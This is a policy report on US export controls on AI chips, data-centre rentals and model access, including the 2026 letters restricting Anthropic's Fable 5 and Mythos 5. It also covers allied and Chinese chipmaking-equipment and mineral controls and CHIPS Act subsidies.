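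### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 avoids that question by regulating the chip instead of the service. It adds section 744.24 to the regulations, which is an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on how an item will be used. An exporter needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any data centre that it knows will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this "a logical extension of existing controls" on selling chips to the same companies.

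"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s. The limit applies to the total computing power a customer rents across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia, each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is about 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence.

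The headquarters test for chip buyers also applies to renters, so a German subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The control covers indirect access as well, so an operator that rents to a Singaporean reseller is still covered if the reseller's customers are Chinese. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

| Customer and rental | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
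|---|---|
| Chinese company, 500 H100s at one data centre | No |
| The same company, 500 H100s at each of two linked data centres | Yes |
| The same company, 500 H100s at each of two unlinked data centres | No |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company, 5,000 H100s | Yes |
| German company with no Chinese parent, 5,000 H100s | No |
| Chinese online shop, 5,000 H100s used only to recommend products | No |

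An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Under the export regulations, this includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chipmaker that sells 20,000 chips to a new operator with one large Chinese client can't protect itself by not asking who will use them. But a seller that asks, gets a plausible false answer and has no other warning has probably not broken the rule.

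The control also applies after the chip is sold. Suppose a Thai data centre buys chips to serve local banks and two years later rents most of them to a Chinese AI company. Although the chips have not moved, export law treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. It still needs one if it puts the chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

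Data centres that were already supplying such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is milder than the usual threat of fines or prison, probably because an operator that continues an existing service has not moved a chip or changed how it is used. BIS can still stop the operator from buying more chips, which is a serious penalty because the industry replaces its hardware every few years.

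BIS will judge applications for rentals case by case, but it presumes that it will refuse a licence for a purchase. This makes it easier for a Chinese company to rent chips in Malaysia than to own them there. The difference makes some sense, because an operator can monitor how much computing power a tenant uses and cut off access, while chips are hard to recover from an owner.

### Gaps and disputes

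John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. The rule closes the largest loophole, but several smaller ones remain.

A Chinese company could rent 7,000 H100s, 700 at each of ten unlinked data centres, without any of the centres needing a licence. Training one large model this way would be difficult because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but the company could still run thousands of small experiments, serve customers or generate training data for another model. Such work takes up most of an AI laboratory's computing. If the company managed to coordinate the ten sites with its own software, BIS would have to decide whether a customer can link data centres that their owners have kept separate.

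The headquarters test is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. A company that Chinese founders set up in Singapore, with no parent in China, appears to fall outside it. BIS could still add such a company to the Entity List, but would have to identify it first.

The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose the next video on a social network, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. Some of the largest Chinese buyers of computing power run both recommender systems and language models, and the same chips can run either. An operator relying on the exemption therefore needs to know what its tenant is running, but cloud companies usually avoid looking, to protect confidentiality. Morrison Foerster lists how this exemption relates to the 90-day deadline among the points that still need to be worked out.

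The control has a larger gap for data centres inside the United States. BIS describes it as a control on overseas data centres, and a chip sale between two American companies is not an export, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a separate rule for domestic data centres that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models.

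Companies dispute how the law applied to past projects as well as how it should apply to future ones. The rule makes a series of statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls these statements "contestable". Their legal status matters because operators could be penalised now for projects that were already unlawful, whereas lawful projects only have to comply from now on. To argue that their projects were lawful, operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions on BIS's own website. Moolenaar's description of a loophole also helps them a little, since using a loophole is legal.

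Morrison Foerster also advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold's size and how BIS adds up linked sites. BIS, which will receive the comments, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". China's commerce ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

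### A control on weights that never took hold

Even a perfect limit on chips would not stop a rival from stealing or buying a finished model. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to address this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models to any country. The rule created control code 4E091 for these weights, covering models that were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and whose developers keep the weights private.

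In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted American developers to store their best models' weights abroad only under strict security. A model consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers set by training. BIS reasoned that most of the value is in the weights, because developers often publish their architectures and competitors can work out many of the others. Training the weights takes a huge computing cluster, but they can be copied onto a storage device. BIS accepted that developers would need to store some weights abroad, because a model runs faster for foreign customers from a nearby data centre.

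The control, 4E091, did not cover published weights. A rival could download a good open model for free, so the control protected only the lead that closed models had over open ones. It was also much harder to enforce than a control on chips, because customs officers can find a crate of servers, but weights can leave over an ordinary internet connection. The main safeguard is the developer's own security.

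Exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The control-list code for model weights stayed in the regulations, unused, until the November 2026 rule removed it. American export law now limits how many chips a Chinese company may rent to train a model, but its control list has no category for the weights of trained models.

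### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter. BIS had used such letters to stop particular chip sales to China, as with the H20. This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

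The letter followed reports of a weakness in the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking. The administration said Anthropic had not taken these reports seriously enough. Amazon had raised the concern with the government, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

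Anthropic had no quick way to tell who was a foreign person, so it switched off both models for everyone. Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere. An email address or a credit card does not show a customer's immigration status. Neither does a user's location, since a French student in Boston is still a foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

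The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It argued that the government should do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and that the letter was not such a process (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. Mayer Brown reports that these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the model meant for general use, remained unavailable.

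The US government fully withdrew the controls four days later. In a letter dated 30 June to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic confirmed this the same day in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and began restoring access on 1 July.

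Under the terms of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cites a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick had already recorded in his 26 June letter a commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases". Neither side has publicly explained what these promises require or how much they changed the models. Based on the published facts, Anthropic may have fixed a real problem in 18 days, or it may have given the government a say in its later releases in exchange for getting its products back.

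### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Both depend on something being exported, and the main legal dispute is whether giving a person access to a model counts as an export.

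The letter covered both sending the model out of the country and "deemed exports", which take place entirely within the United States. The regulations define a deemed export as a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. For example, if a Californian chip company shows its controlled designs to a German engineer on a work visa, this legally counts as an export to Germany, because the engineer can carry the knowledge home.

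Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable does not release its weights, architecture or code, because the user only types a prompt and receives an answer. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The letter had a stronger legal basis for restricting Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom work directly with weights. Yet Lutnick lifted the restriction on employees' access to Mythos 5 first and kept Fable 5 from ordinary customers, for whom his legal case was weakest.

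The government's best counterargument rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model enough questions to train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If the technology in a model is what the model can do, a customer with unlimited access can copy some of that technology.

Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which they mostly can't. With enough effort, a skilled engineer can recover much of the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. So the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to make something a release. The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export, though a Fable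 user abroad doesn't receive object code either. Distillation also takes a great many queries, so it would justify limits on heavy use or on rival AI companies far better than a ban on a Canadian lawyer.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory, that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the argument about release, because the user clearly receives the answer. It would also fit the reported worry about hacking, since working attack code is dangerous whoever owns the weights. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help anyone make. Mayer Brown similarly points out that a model counts as "technology" only if it is necessary for developing, producing or using something else.

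The facts support using the military-intelligence provision more than the letter's terms do. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had already used one of Anthropic's models for espionage, so officials had grounds to fear that foreign intelligence services would use a stronger one. They could also argue that a Chinese spy can pose as a customer from any country. But that includes the United States, and the letter did not restrict Americans' access. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this provision to cover every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

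Other laws would not have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so its powers cover access more clearly. But the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Code 4E091 was technically still in the regulations in June, but it covered sending a model's weights abroad and would not have applied to a user who only asks the model questions.

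### A lawsuit without an answer

On 23 June 2026 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government in the federal court in Washington. Legion, which has employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. It said each day without the model threatened its survival, according to TechSpot. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and signalled that it would also seek an order to stop the government enforcing it.

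Legion mainly argues that the Commerce Department went beyond the powers Congress gave it. Legion has few other arguments available, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from ordinary court review, in which a judge asks whether an agency gave good reasons and followed proper procedure. A challenger has to show that the agency lacked the power to act at all or violated the Constitution.

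Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no court is known to have ruled on the legal question. The government can argue that there is nothing left to cancel. Legion could answer that the department might impose such controls again, and that an order lasting 18 days will always end before a court can judge it. Kessler gave this answer some support in July, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for new models in the president's June executive order.

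Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that a licence application gets, and said that is-informed letters do not need it. Skipping the review lets the government act quickly in an emergency, and a few days could matter if a model really were helping attackers break into hospitals. It also lets one department shut down a product worldwide without giving reasons, while a competitor with a similar model carries on. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

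As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use 0Y521, a temporary category in the regulations for items it wants to control before it has agreed on a permanent listing. BIS could then publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so every developer would know the limit in advance. That would solve the problem of secrecy, but a court might still have to decide whether a foreign customer who asks a listed model a question has received an export.

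## Controls on chipmaking, and China's answer

A country that can't buy advanced chips can try to make them, so a state that restricts chips soon has to restrict the machines that chip factories need. The United States began restricting both with a single rule in October 2022. But American companies make only part of this equipment, and the most important machine comes from the Netherlands. Equipment controls therefore depend on allies more than the licences for Nvidia's chips do. China supplies minerals and simple parts that foreign manufacturers need, and since 2023 it has restricted some of those exports.

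### What the machines do

A factory builds a chip on a silicon wafer in dozens of layers. For each layer, a deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of metal or insulator, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine adds a light-sensitive coating, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. An etching machine then uses reactive gas to remove the film wherever the coating no longer protects it. The factory cleans and measures the wafer before starting the next layer.

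Lithography limits how small the pattern can be. The finest half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

d = k × λ ÷ NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a process factor that can't go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. These "immersion" machines can print a half-pitch of about 38 nanometres. A standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres and reaches about 13. (Names such as "7-nanometre" refer to generations of technology and no longer describe a measurement on the chip.)

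EUV light is hard to produce and direct. ASML's machines make it by firing lasers at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV machine to market. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

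Older machines can still make fairly advanced chips. With immersion DUV, a factory prints part of a dense pattern, etches it, and then prints the rest in the gaps. SMIC made a 7-nanometre-class processor for a Huawei phone this way in 2023. The method needs more machine time, and each additional exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. If a factory needed 20 extra steps and each ruined 1% of the chips, only 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82%, would survive them. Withholding EUV therefore makes advanced chips scarcer and more expensive but doesn't prevent their production, which is why later controls also covered immersion machines.

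### The American rules of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for almost any American item that the exporter knew would help a factory in China make advanced chips. Advanced chips meant processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to support such factories, even if no American goods were involved, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

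A year later BIS claimed authority over some of ASML's immersion machines. A foreign product shipped to China normally falls under US export law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. BIS lowered the threshold to zero for certain immersion machines going to advanced factories, so a single American component brought a machine under US law unless the exporting country had its own control.

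The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the third round of controls, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), in December 2024. It covered more equipment and created new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One version applies to listed types of machine going to China, and another applies to a wider range of goods going to 16 companies that BIS marked on its Entity List for their part in advanced chipmaking. In January 2025, BIS extended the second version to factories making advanced processors or DRAM, whether or not they were on the list. It also added controls on parts that make older DUV machines more precise.

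The December rule was the first to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. Exporters need a licence if the memory's bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, as every type in production at the time did. The rule matters most to the two South Korean makers, Samsung and SK hynix. Memory already mounted beside a processor counts as part of that chip, so Nvidia could still ship its H20 to China with HBM on board.

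HBM consists of stacked DRAM, so BIS also wanted to keep Chinese memory factories from making their own. In December it replaced "18 nanometres" in its definition with values from an industry roadmap, which covered memory with a cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that these values came from a theoretical model, and that real 18-nanometre memory could fall outside them. The definition therefore left out some of the factories it was meant to cover. About six weeks later, BIS raised the cell-size limit to 0.0026, lowered the density threshold to 0.20, and added a test for dies with more than 3,000 of the vertical connections used in stacking.

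### Allied consent, and the threat behind it

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Its export licence expired in 2019, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew it. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on further limits, which they did not publish.

Japan acted first, adding 23 types of equipment to its licensing list in July 2023, including machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and lithography. The list does not name China, but China is not among the 42 friendly countries to which exporters can ship under easier terms. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, and a year later it added two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, over which BIS had claimed authority in 2023. The addition returned licensing decisions for those models to the Dutch government,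 which suggests that American leverage played some part in Dutch consent. In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment.

The December 2024 rule turned this bargain into law. BIS exempted exports from a list of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from the new foreign direct product rules because those countries could apply their own controls. South Korea and Taiwan were not on the list, so equipment makers there had to follow American rules directly. The exemption thus gave governments a reason to adopt similar controls and to keep them.

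Washington needs this cooperation because Dutch officials can inspect a machine before it leaves the Netherlands and find out what ASML's engineers do in China, while BIS would mostly have to rely on ASML's own account. The American threat is still credible, because ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego and can't easily do without American parts.

Samsung and SK hynix own large memory factories in China, and BIS had let them bring in American equipment without individual licences. In August 2025, BIS announced that this would end. It then gave them annual licences for 2026, which kept the factories running, but the companies now need American approval each year.

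### The dispute over the MATCH Act

Congress may soon set a deadline for allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, rather than leave the matter to negotiation. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill includes the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) in November, the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable limits on selling and servicing the equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. Ma (2026) writes in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* that the bill is expected to cover both sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines.

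A ban on servicing immersion machines could matter more than a ban on selling them. Chinese factories already own many of these machines, which would keep running if only new sales were banned. Without spare parts, software and regular adjustment, they would gradually become less accurate and less reliable. A servicing ban would also make ASML break its promises to customers.

The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It also objects that the bill would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." He is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop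 the bill. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it, and the Dutch and the EU will consider countermeasures.

People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) also reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, voiced serious concerns. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in a quarrel between allies, but both men made their statements publicly. On 9 December, ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported that Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington to lobby against the bill.

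The Dutch already license exports of the machines in question. They object to losing the power to decide, not to export controls themselves. Supporters of the bill can answer that current rules let ASML sell machines that an American company might not be allowed to sell, and that three years of diplomacy have not removed this difference.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has money at stake, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from more than a third in 2024. Dassen is probably right that the bill would speed up this work, because Chinese toolmakers would gain customers who now prefer ASML. But China's government has already been pushing factories to use domestic equipment, and that effort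 would continue without the bill.

### The foundry rule

A Chinese company can also get advanced chips by ordering them from a foreign foundry under another company's name. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025.

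A foundry can't easily tell whether a customer's chip will exceed the performance limits set by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It may have no contractual right to study the design, and a design file does not clearly show how fast the finished chip will be. A customer can also order a modest die and have another company package several together. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but then found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits.

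The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a processor or other logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, the law presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorised". BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS.
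- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies gives the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up all the dies in the package. With a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up 300 square millimetres, which is bigger than a phone processor but less than half the size of an H100. A foundry can check die area and transistor density for itself, unlike a customer's claims about speed.

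Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Under the 2025 text, a designer that wants authorised status after 13 April 2026 has to apply for approval, and loses it 180 days after applying.

The November 2026 rule removed the second and third routes for many designers. It affects those located in, or with an ultimate parent from, the country groups that include China and Russia, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). A low transistor count no longer helps them. The rule is meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia from splitting an AI chip into dies that each pass the test.

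| Designer of a 20-billion-transistor chip made at TSMC | Before November 2026 | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple (approved) | Presumption does not apply | No change |
| Small German company, not approved | Authorised status or transistor count | No change |
| Small Singaporean company, not approved | Transistor count | Must become approved, or the foundry treats the chip as restricted |
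| Chinese company | Transistor count | Foundry treats the chip as restricted |

The last row could have the largest effect. Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor, which TSMC made, has about 19 billion transistors and would have passed the old test. A company with a Chinese parent can't become an approved designer, so a similar order would now need a licence, even though phone chips aren't used to train AI models. South Korean companies could also lose business, because smaller designers were the main users of the closed routes and six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean.

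In August, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China was still asking whether the foundry rule remained in force. BIS has since amended the rule, which at least makes clear that it does.

### China's minerals

China controls exports through its commerce ministry, mainly under the Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020. China's limits on what its companies may buy are usually less formal.

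| Measure | Legal form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium, August 2023 | Export licences | In force |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, December 2024 | Export ban | Suspended from November 2025 to 27 November 2026 |
| Seven rare earths and magnets made with them, April 2025 | Export licences | In force, with easier licences for some buyers |
| More rare earths, and foreign goods containing them, October 2025 | Export licences with reach outside China | Suspended from November 2025 to 10 November 2026 |
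| Products of Nexperia's Chinese plants, October 2025 | Export ban on one company | Exemptions for civilian use since November 2025 |
| Nvidia's AI chips | Mostly unpublished instructions to buyers | Nvidia expects no data-centre sales |
| Domestic chips and equipment | Procurement rules and unpublished conditions | Price preference since January 2026; equipment quota reported in December 2025 |

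China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and more than half of its germanium, used in optical fibre and night-vision lenses. Exports of both fell almost to nothing when China began requiring export licences, then partly recovered. In December 2024, China banned sales of both to the United States, one day after the American rule on chipmaking equipment and memory. AI processors are made mainly of silicon, so the ban put more pressure on defence and telecommunications companies than on Nvidia.

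Rare earths gave China more leverage. Magnets made with them go into cars, missiles and the motors that position wafers in chipmaking machines. Within weeks of China's April 2025 licensing requirement, car companies were short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week. Slow approval of licences caused the shortage without an export ban, and it helped bring about the trade deal in which Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again.

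In October 2025 the commerce ministry went further and copied the American method. Under its plan, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. The ministry would decide case by case whether to license uses in processors at 14 nanometres or below. It suspended the plan after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, before the requirement for foreign companies took effect.

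In exchange, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by those on it. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) reports that BIS has moved the end of that suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. BIS would have had little reason to do this if China had let its own suspension of rare-earth controls lapse, so China's October 2025 controls are probably still on hold. The truce left the earlier licence requirements in place, and China can slow those exports again without announcing a new policy.

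### Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule was also part of the background to a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple transistors and diodes, of which a car contains hundreds. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, so the rule would have extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia. On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take power over the company's major decisions. The government said it feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court then suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under independent management.

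China's commerce ministry responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package around 70% of its products. Within weeks, Honda cut production in North America and other carmakers warned of stoppages. In November, China began granting exemptions for civilian buyers, and the Dutch government suspended its order on the 19th.

The company remained divided. Its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the main Chinese plant, which looked for its own suppliers. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of the company's management and kept Zhang suspended. The Dutch government has denied acting for Washington, but court papers show that American officials told it in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid the restrictions. If BIS lets the Affiliates Rule take effect again in January 2027, Nexperia will again need an exemption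 or a change of ownership.

### Limits on what Chinese companies may buy

China's government has used formal law against at least one American chipmaker. In 2023, after a cybersecurity review, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. It has mostly given its instructions about Nvidia in private. In September 2025, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for China, according to the *Financial Times*. Reuters reported that customs officers were told in January 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was not permitted, and that some large companies received conditional approval to buy it later that month.

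China's limits on chip purchases are unwritten, so companies can't challenge them in court, and officials can relax them for one buyer without changing policy for the rest. BIS's private letters to American companies give the US government some of the same advantages, though the letters do put the requirement in writing. The Chinese limits have been effective, since few of the H200s that BIS approved have arrived.

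Other measures help Chinese suppliers find buyers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that state-funded data centres less than 30% complete had to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Since January 2026, public buyers comparing bids have treated goods made in China as 20% cheaper than they are. This preference is a published rule, and foreign companies can qualify by manufacturing in China.

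The rule for chip factories is unpublished, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that companies seeking permission to build or expand a factory have to show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese. Officials relax the rule for advanced production lines where Chinese machines are not yet good enough. Lithography is the clearest case, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still expects new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond. The quota has more effect in etching, deposition and cleaning, where Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC already sell machines that can replace American and Japanese ones.

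## Subsidies, state shareholdings and limits on investment

Governments that want more chipmaking at home usually have to help pay for the factories. A factory for advanced chips costs $20 billion or more, most of it for machines that age quickly, and its owner has to spend nearly all of that before selling any chips.

### Why a factory may not pay for itself

A $20 billion factory that can process 30,000 wafers a month would need to earn about $11,100 on each wafer to recover its construction cost in five years, not counting wages, materials and power. That assumes it runs at full capacity. At 60% of capacity, it would need $18,500. TSMC reportedly charges around $20,000 for a wafer made with its 3-nanometre process, so at that price the factory can be very profitable when full but loses money when half empty.

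Companies want customers before they build chip factories. Intel has delayed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand, and warned in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, estimated that building and running a chip factory for ten years costs about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. They attributed 40 to 70% of the gap to government incentives. The lobby wanted subsidies, so the estimate may be high. Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, which buys chips from TSMC, gave a lower figure in 2025, saying that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost 5 to 20% more than those from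 Taiwan. The American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022.

### A grant and a tax credit on one factory

The United States subsidises chip factories mainly through grants and a tax credit. Samsung's grant of about $4.7 billion for its Texas factories came to 12.8% of their expected cost of $37 billion. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set the tax credit at 25%, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. The table applies these rates to the $20 billion factory and assumes that its whole cost qualifies for the credit, although land and offices don't.

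| | With the 25% credit | With the 35% credit |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (12.8%) | $2.56 billion | $2.56 billion |
| Tax credit | $5.00 billion | $7.00 billion |
| Total public support | $7.56 billion | $9.56 billion |
| Left for the company to pay | $12.44 billion | $10.44 billion |

If running the factory for ten years costs another $20 billion, a 30% cost disadvantage against Taiwan comes to about $9.2 billion. The older package is worth less than that, and the newer one just covers it. The support also reduces the financial risk of idle capacity. With the 35% credit, the company has to recover only about $9,700 per wafer at 60% of capacity, less than it would need at full capacity without subsidies.

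In this example the tax credit is worth almost three times as much as the grant, although grants get most of the attention. Officials choose who gets a grant and negotiate the terms, while any eligible company that builds can claim the credit, in cash if it owes too little tax. The credit has no overall cap, so its cost to the Treasury rises with every new factory. It covers only projects on which construction begins by the end of 2026.

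### How a CHIPS Act award works

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for factories and their suppliers, and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department invited the first applications in February 2023. It gave promising applicants a preliminary, non-binding agreement, checked their finances and plans, and then negotiated a final contract. Samsung received its preliminary agreement in April 2024 and its final award that December, three years after announcing its new Texas factory. Wolfspeed, which makes power chips, received a preliminary agreement for $750 million in October 2024 but still had no final award by June 2026.

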